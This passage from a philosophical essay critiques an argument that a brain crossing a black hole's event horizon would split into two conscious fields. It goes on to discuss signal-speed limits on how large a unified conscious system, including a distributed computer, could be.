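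The toy model is a poor account of brains, however. Sendall requires a conscious field to lie within an SCC, but in the toy model the field fills the whole SCC. The fly's giant component would then support a single experience, including neurons that only keep the legs in step. A driver would merge with the car through the loop that runs through the steering wheel, and two speakers would merge through the loop of their conversation. Gómez-Emilsson doesn't claim that the brain runs PageRank, and the model only illustrates how wholes could form and act. Its holistic step is also less mysterious than it looks, because a computer carries it out by passing weights from neighbour to neighbour about 15 or 20 times.

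The model's nodes are elements of experience by stipulation, so the choice of nodes becomes a problem only when someone applies the model to brain tissue. If C and D are separate nodes in the five-node graph, there are two subjects, and if they are one column, there is one. In a later essay, Gómez-Emilsson raises the same objection to theories that bind networks of oscillating neurons, because the modeller decides which neurons belong to the network. He thinks that only a system whose own activity generates its units could solve the problem completely, and he offers the SCCs of a constantly changing graph as a toy example. But the model has to begin with a list of nodes, and its rules for creating and removing nodes don't determine which parts of a brain the first ones are.

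## A brain crossing a black hole's event horizon

The components of a brain's causal graph depend on the nodes and time window a theorist chooses. Sendall argues that they also depend on where the brain is. In the first version of his paper, from December 2025, he imagines a brain that lies partly inside a black hole. Its tissue is intact and its neurons work normally, but he concludes that it now supports two conscious fields instead of one.

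### A boundary that signals cross only one way

An event horizon is the edge of a region from which nothing, not even light, can escape. Hamilton and Lisle, in *The river model of black holes*, picture space as a river that flows into the hole and speeds up as it gets closer. Light is like a fish that always swims at the same speed through the water. Far from the hole, the current is slow enough for a fish to swim upstream. At the horizon, the water flows inward at the speed of light, so a fish that swims outward stays in the same place. Further in, the current sweeps every fish towards the centre. The model is mathematically sound and gives the same results as the standard description of a black hole.

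A brain could reach the horizon undamaged if the black hole were large enough. Gravity pulls harder on the near side of a falling body than on the far side, and a small hole would tear a brain apart. At the horizon of a hole with 300 million times the Sun's mass, the pull on the two sides of a brain 15 centimetres across would differ by about two billionths of the strength of gravity at Earth's surface. After crossing the horizon, the brain would have about half an hour before it reached the centre.

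Sendall's argument has five steps:

1. Some theories of consciousness require the parts that support one field to share a strongly connected component (SCC) over an integration window τ.
2. When a brain lies across the horizon, signals can pass from the outer part to the inner part but not back.
3. No SCC can therefore include parts on both sides.
4. The inner and outer parts may each still contain an SCC that meets the theory's own standard for a field.
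5. These theories must then count two fields, although nothing has damaged the brain.

In his account, the outer field loses its neurons as they cross the horizon, until too few remain to support any experience. The inner field continues, and for a while it receives signals from the outer field but can't send any back. Quantum entanglement across the horizon would not reunite the two fields, because entanglement can't carry a signal.

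Since the brain's particles and organisation are the same before and during the crossing, Sendall concludes that the number of subjects depends on the shape of the surrounding spacetime as well as on the brain. Mørch had shown that under IIT a subject's existence depends on its surroundings, but her examples involved adding other physical systems, whereas Sendall claims that a change in geometry is enough to affect whether a subject exists. In *From Grounding to Stabilisation*, Sendall (2026) repeats the case with the frontal lobe inside the horizon and the back of the brain outside, and says that the brain undergoes "immediate causal disintegration".

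The equivalence principle, a foundation of general relativity, raises an objection. It holds that in a small enough region, a freely falling observer finds the same physics as in empty space far from any mass. If nothing unusual happens to a falling brain, there seems to be no reason for its experience to divide. Sendall answers that the principle governs local physics, while the unity of a field depends on whether signals can make a round trip between separate places. Every neuron could work normally while the loops between neurons failed. He concludes that anyone who accepts one of these theories has to deny that consciousness depends only on local physics.

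### Half a nanosecond

The argument treats the horizon as a fixed wall that a brain can straddle. According to *Why ghosts don't touch* (Kassner, 2016), this is a very common misconception. To anyone falling freely through it, the horizon moves outward at the speed of light. In the river picture, space flows into the black hole like water, and a falling brain drifts with it. Light directed outward at the horizon only holds its place against the flow, so the horizon passes the brain at the speed of light.

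The horizon therefore crosses a brain 15 centimetres wide in about half a nanosecond. A nerve signal moving at 10 metres per second travels 5 nanometres in that time, less than the thickness of a cell membrane.

The horizon passes every freely falling observer at the speed of light, so it crosses a brain in half a nanosecond however gently the brain arrives. Sendall's first version also describes an impossible crossing, in which a brain drifts through the horizon at walking pace. At that pace the crossing would take about a tenth of a second, as long as his shortest integration window, and he infers that the choice of entry speed alone could divide an ordinary brain.

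Suppose that the front of the brain has just crossed the horizon and sends a flash of light to the back. The flash can't leave the hole, but it still reaches the back of the brain, which is falling in too. Kassner gives the example of an astronaut, Alice, who falls in feet first. Light that leaves her feet as they cross the horizon reaches her eyes just as her eyes cross, so she never loses sight of her feet. If Bob falls in close behind her, the two can exchange messages the whole way, although no signal gets out through the horizon.

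Nerve signals travel far slower than light. At 10 metres per second, a signal takes 30 milliseconds to cross the brain and return, and it takes just as long when the horizon passes through the brain during the trip. Every loop that closes within τ in ordinary space therefore also closes within τ during the crossing.

Step 2 of the argument is thus true only of places. No signal goes from a place inside the horizon to a place outside it, but the nodes of a causal graph are parts of a brain, and the outer parts cross the horizon too. Sendall can't avoid this problem by making the nodes events, each at one place and one time. An event never influences its own past, so a graph of events contains no loops, and nobody would have a unified field, even far from a black hole.

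Sendall could still insist that the brain is divided for that half nanosecond, but light from a lamp divides a brain in the same way. When someone switches on a lamp to the left of your head, the leading edge of its light crosses your brain in half a nanosecond. Influence can pass from the region ahead of that edge into the region behind it, but not back, because a signal would have to overtake the light. If such a brief division could split a conscious field, switching on a lamp would split one too.

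Gawelczyk, Polonyi and colleagues (2012), in *Exchange of signals around the event horizon in Schwarzschild space-time*, point out that the particles of any solid body hold one another in place through two-way influence. They consider an exotic scenario in which two-way contact ends at the horizon, and find that a solid rod would fall apart into its particles as it crossed. In their other scenario, which agrees with Kassner's analysis, contact continues inside and the rod survives. This is a further difficulty for Sendall, who needs the loops to break while the tissue stays intact, because a horizon that blocked all influence in one direction would also break the tissue.

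His answer to the equivalence principle fails for a related reason. The principle applies to small regions of spacetime, not just to the path of each neuron. The region here is 15 centimetres wide and lasts less than a second, while a hole of 300 million solar masses has a horizon nearly a billion kilometres in radius. The region is small enough for the principle to cover a signal's round trip between two parts of the brain. Sendall and Kassner both leave aside the conjecture that quantum effects create a "firewall" of energy at the horizon, which would destroy a brain instead of dividing it.

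The definition of an event horizon also makes it a strange boundary for experience. *What Do Black Holes Teach Us About Wigner's Friend?* (2026) explains that physicists define the inside of a black hole as every point from which no signal can reach the infinite future. The horizon's present position therefore depends on what falls in later. Suppose a huge, thin shell of matter is collapsing from all sides towards a woman floating in empty space. Space inside the shell is perfectly flat, but the horizon starts to grow at the centre before the shell arrives, and it can pass through her head without her noticing. If horizons divided conscious fields, the number of subjects in her head at that moment would depend on whether a shell was on its way. Sendall could accept this, since he ties unity to the global structure of spacetime, but then the facts about someone's present experience would depend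 on the future.

### Parts that stay outside

A horizon can still break a loop if one part of a system falls in and another never does. Kassner notes that Bob might escape the horizon by firing his thrusters, but he would then also outrun Alice's signal. Similarly, if one of two radio-linked units of a machine fell in while the other used its rockets to stay out, the outer unit would receive nothing that the inner one sent after crossing. The two would no longer share an SCC, so Sendall's conclusion follows in this case.

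This case is much more ordinary than a brain divided by geometry alone. One unit has accelerated away from the other, which changes the graph in the same way as cutting a cable.

Nobody could hold a brain still across the horizon without destroying the tissue. Holding something still at a distance *d* of 15 centimetres outside a large hole's horizon requires an acceleration of *c*²/*d*, about 6 × 10¹⁶ times the gravity on Earth. *Tensile Strength and the Mining of Black Holes* (2012) argues that only ropes under tension can hold anything fixed near a black hole. Even the strongest rope that physics allows, if it is uniform and reaches down to the horizon, uses all its strength to support its own weight. *The bound on viscosity and the generalized second law of thermodynamics* (2007), however, argues that slowly lowering a rope to the horizon is possible in principle. Neither result would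 help with a brain that is partly inside, because nothing can keep the inner part from falling. The outer part must either follow or tear away.

Part of the brain could also stay outside by orbiting, without rockets or ropes. The closest stable orbit around a hole that doesn't rotate has three times the radius of the horizon. For a hole of 300 million solar masses, light needs more than an hour and a half to travel between that orbit and the horizon, so no loop between them could fit within τ. Around a hole of 2,000 solar masses, the orbit is close enough for such a loop, but at the horizon the pull on the two sides of a brain would differ by about 40 times Earth's surface gravity.

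Falling bodies can lose two-way contact if they are far enough apart. In Kassner's second scenario, Bob follows Alice after a long delay. Once he is inside, nothing he sends can reach her before she hits the centre, but he still receives her signals. His signals travel inward, the direction that Sendall's argument leaves open, and they fail because Alice runs out of time, not because the horizon blocks them. If both fall from rest far away into the hole of 300 million solar masses, this happens only if Bob crosses the horizon more than about 14 minutes after Alice. Delays that long already exceed any half-second limit.

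### The February 2026 revision

Sendall rewrote the argument around the Reciprocal Coherence Kernel, which persists only while its longest round trip, Λ, fits within τ. The new version distinguishes outcomes that the first did not. A system's causal graph can break into pieces while a kernel survives in one of them. A kernel can also fail because its signals take too long to return, even though every part still works. Sendall calls this "cessation by dimensional exclusion" when it happens at a horizon. Whether it is the death of a subject depends on whether the theory identifies the subject with the physical parts or with the kernel, a question he leaves to the theory.

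The revised conclusion is much more cautious. The first version concluded that two first-person fields emerge at the horizon and that geometry is the missing variable in the hard problem of why physical processes give rise to experience at all. The revision concludes only that certain theories must attribute unity differently when signals can't return, and says this doesn't settle questions about survival or personal identity. Its reply on the equivalence principle no longer relies on the slow crossing. But the revision still assumes that the field divides at the horizon and uses this as evidence against the view that unity depends only on local physical states.

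The new condition has the same problem. If one part stays outside forever, Λ is infinite and no kernel can include both parts. If the whole brain falls in, Λ is about 30 milliseconds for signals moving at 10 metres per second, the same as on Earth. Under the revision, the kernel outside the horizon can shrink until it no longer meets the theory's standard. For a brain in free fall, this would take half a nanosecond, but the shortest window for deciding whether a kernel exists is 200 million times longer.

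The result would be different on a clock far from the hole. To a distant observer, the falling brain slows down without limit and never quite crosses the horizon. The round trips take longer and longer, but so do the processes inside each neuron, and the brain would end up with no kernel instead of two. A conscious field presumably depends on the brain's own time, in which nothing slows down.

A weaker version of the idea that spacetime affects unity still holds. Mass delays light that passes near it. The Sun, for example, adds about a fifth of a millisecond to the trip of a radar signal that grazes it on the way to another planet and back. If a system's slowest round trip were just under τ, such a delay could push it over the limit without any change to the system's parts. The effect is negligible for a brain, whose signals are tens of millions of times slower than light.

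### How far apart the parts of one field can be

The round-trip condition limits the size of a field even without a black hole. If two parts of the field exchange signals directly, the distance between them can be at most the signal's speed multiplied by half the time window.

| Signal | Speed | Limit for τ = 100 ms | Limit for τ = 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light in empty space | 300,000 km/s | 15,000 km | 75,000 km |
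| Light in optical fibre | about 200,000 km/s | 10,000 km | 50,000 km |
| Fast nerve fibre | 100 m/s | 5 m | 25 m |
| Moderately fast nerve fibre | 10 m/s | 50 cm | 2.5 m |
| Slow nerve fibre | 1 m/s | 5 cm | 25 cm |

Sendall's first version puts the size limit at billions of kilometres for windows of hundreds of milliseconds, more than 10,000 times too large. The limit for light is irrelevant to brains. For nerve signals, the limit is close to the size of a real head, and a human brain with slow fibres and a short window would exceed it. Conduction speed therefore matters far more to a brain's unity than spacetime geometry does.

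*Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026) develops this into a formula, D ≤ κvθ. D is the greatest distance between the sites that support one conscious moment, v is the signal speed, θ is the window, and κ depends on which sites have to exchange signals. If every pair must complete a round trip within the window, κ is one half and the formula gives the same limits as the table. If each site only has to exchange signals with a central hub, κ is 1 and the system can be twice as wide. At 10 metres per second with a 20-millisecond window, the limit is 10 centimetres for the first layout and 20 for the second, so a human brain 15 centimetres across is within only the second limit.

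In general, κ is half the number of steps between the two sites furthest apart in the network. A chain of sites that each exchange signals only with their neighbours can therefore be any length, because each extra link raises the limit. Bennett's main claim, that a mind "can only get so big", holds only if something restricts the number of steps. Sendall's condition does, because it requires a round trip between every pair of sites, however many steps lie between them.

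Bennett treats the horizon as a limiting case of the formula, in which the round-trip speed is zero and no system of any size can span the horizon. This is correct for a system that keeps one part outside, but signals in a falling brain keep their usual speed.

Both limits depend on the window, so an advocate of some very large mind could propose a longer one. Bennett's partial answer is that if the contents of a conscious moment have to overlap in time, and overlap only because each one lasts, then the window can't be longer than the contents last. Patterns of activity in the cortex last roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds, though the contents of a slower system might last far longer. In an ant colony 10 metres across, an ant walking a centimetre per second takes about 17 minutes to carry a message from one side to the other, so no field based on millisecond events in the ants' brains could cover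 the colony. But the distribution of scent trails can last for hours, and a window that long would allow a field of this size. Bennett doubts that scent trails are the right sort of content, which is a judgement about consciousness that doesn't follow from the formula.

### Widely distributed machines

In his revision, Sendall asks whether geometry also sets hard limits on computing systems spread across planets or stars. Under the round-trip condition it does, once the window is fixed. A data centre 100 metres across is well within the limit for a window borrowed from the human brain, because light in a fibre could make the round trip about 100,000 times in 100 milliseconds. Two data centres on opposite sides of the Earth, joined by 20,000 kilometres of fibre, need at least 200 milliseconds, so they fail with the shortest of Sendall's windows and pass with the longest. A computer on the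 Earth and another on the Moon need about 2.6 seconds, so they could not support one field under any window in his range. Switching and computing delays in real networks lower the limits further.

With brain implants, delay can matter more than distance. Bennett considers an implant connected to a processor a few metres away, with a round trip of 10 milliseconds and a window of 20 to 50 milliseconds. The round trip fits within the window, so the person and the machine could in principle share one conscious moment. If the processor were on a distant server and the delay exceeded the window, Bennett says there would be two agents taking turns.

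Bennett's theory also requires an instant at which all the contents of a moment are present together. He argues that a language model in a data centre may fail this requirement, not because of its size but because conventional hardware updates only a fraction of the model's values in each clock cycle. This is less convincing, since he also proves that contents which persist to the end of the window overlap, and computer memory holds values while the processor works on others. The requirement is also hard to apply to very large systems. An observer on the ground and an astronaut in a low orbit can disagree by almost a microsecond about which events at sites 10,000 kilometres apart are simultaneous, and a modern chip goes through more than a thousand clock cycles in that time.

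IIT doesn't limit the length of a signal's round trip, so it doesn't exclude a planet-sized subject for its size alone. Its exclusion postulate would probably exclude it anyway, because the small, fast circuits at each site are likely to have a higher φs than the slow network that joins them.

For machines, the main uncertainty is still the length of the window, τ. Sendall allows τ to differ between classes of system, so a machine's window need not match a brain's. Light can travel 150 metres and back in one microsecond, so a window that short would limit a field to about the size of a large building. A window of one hour would allow a single field to extend over 540 million kilometres, more than three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. No one has proposed a way to measure the right value for a machine.
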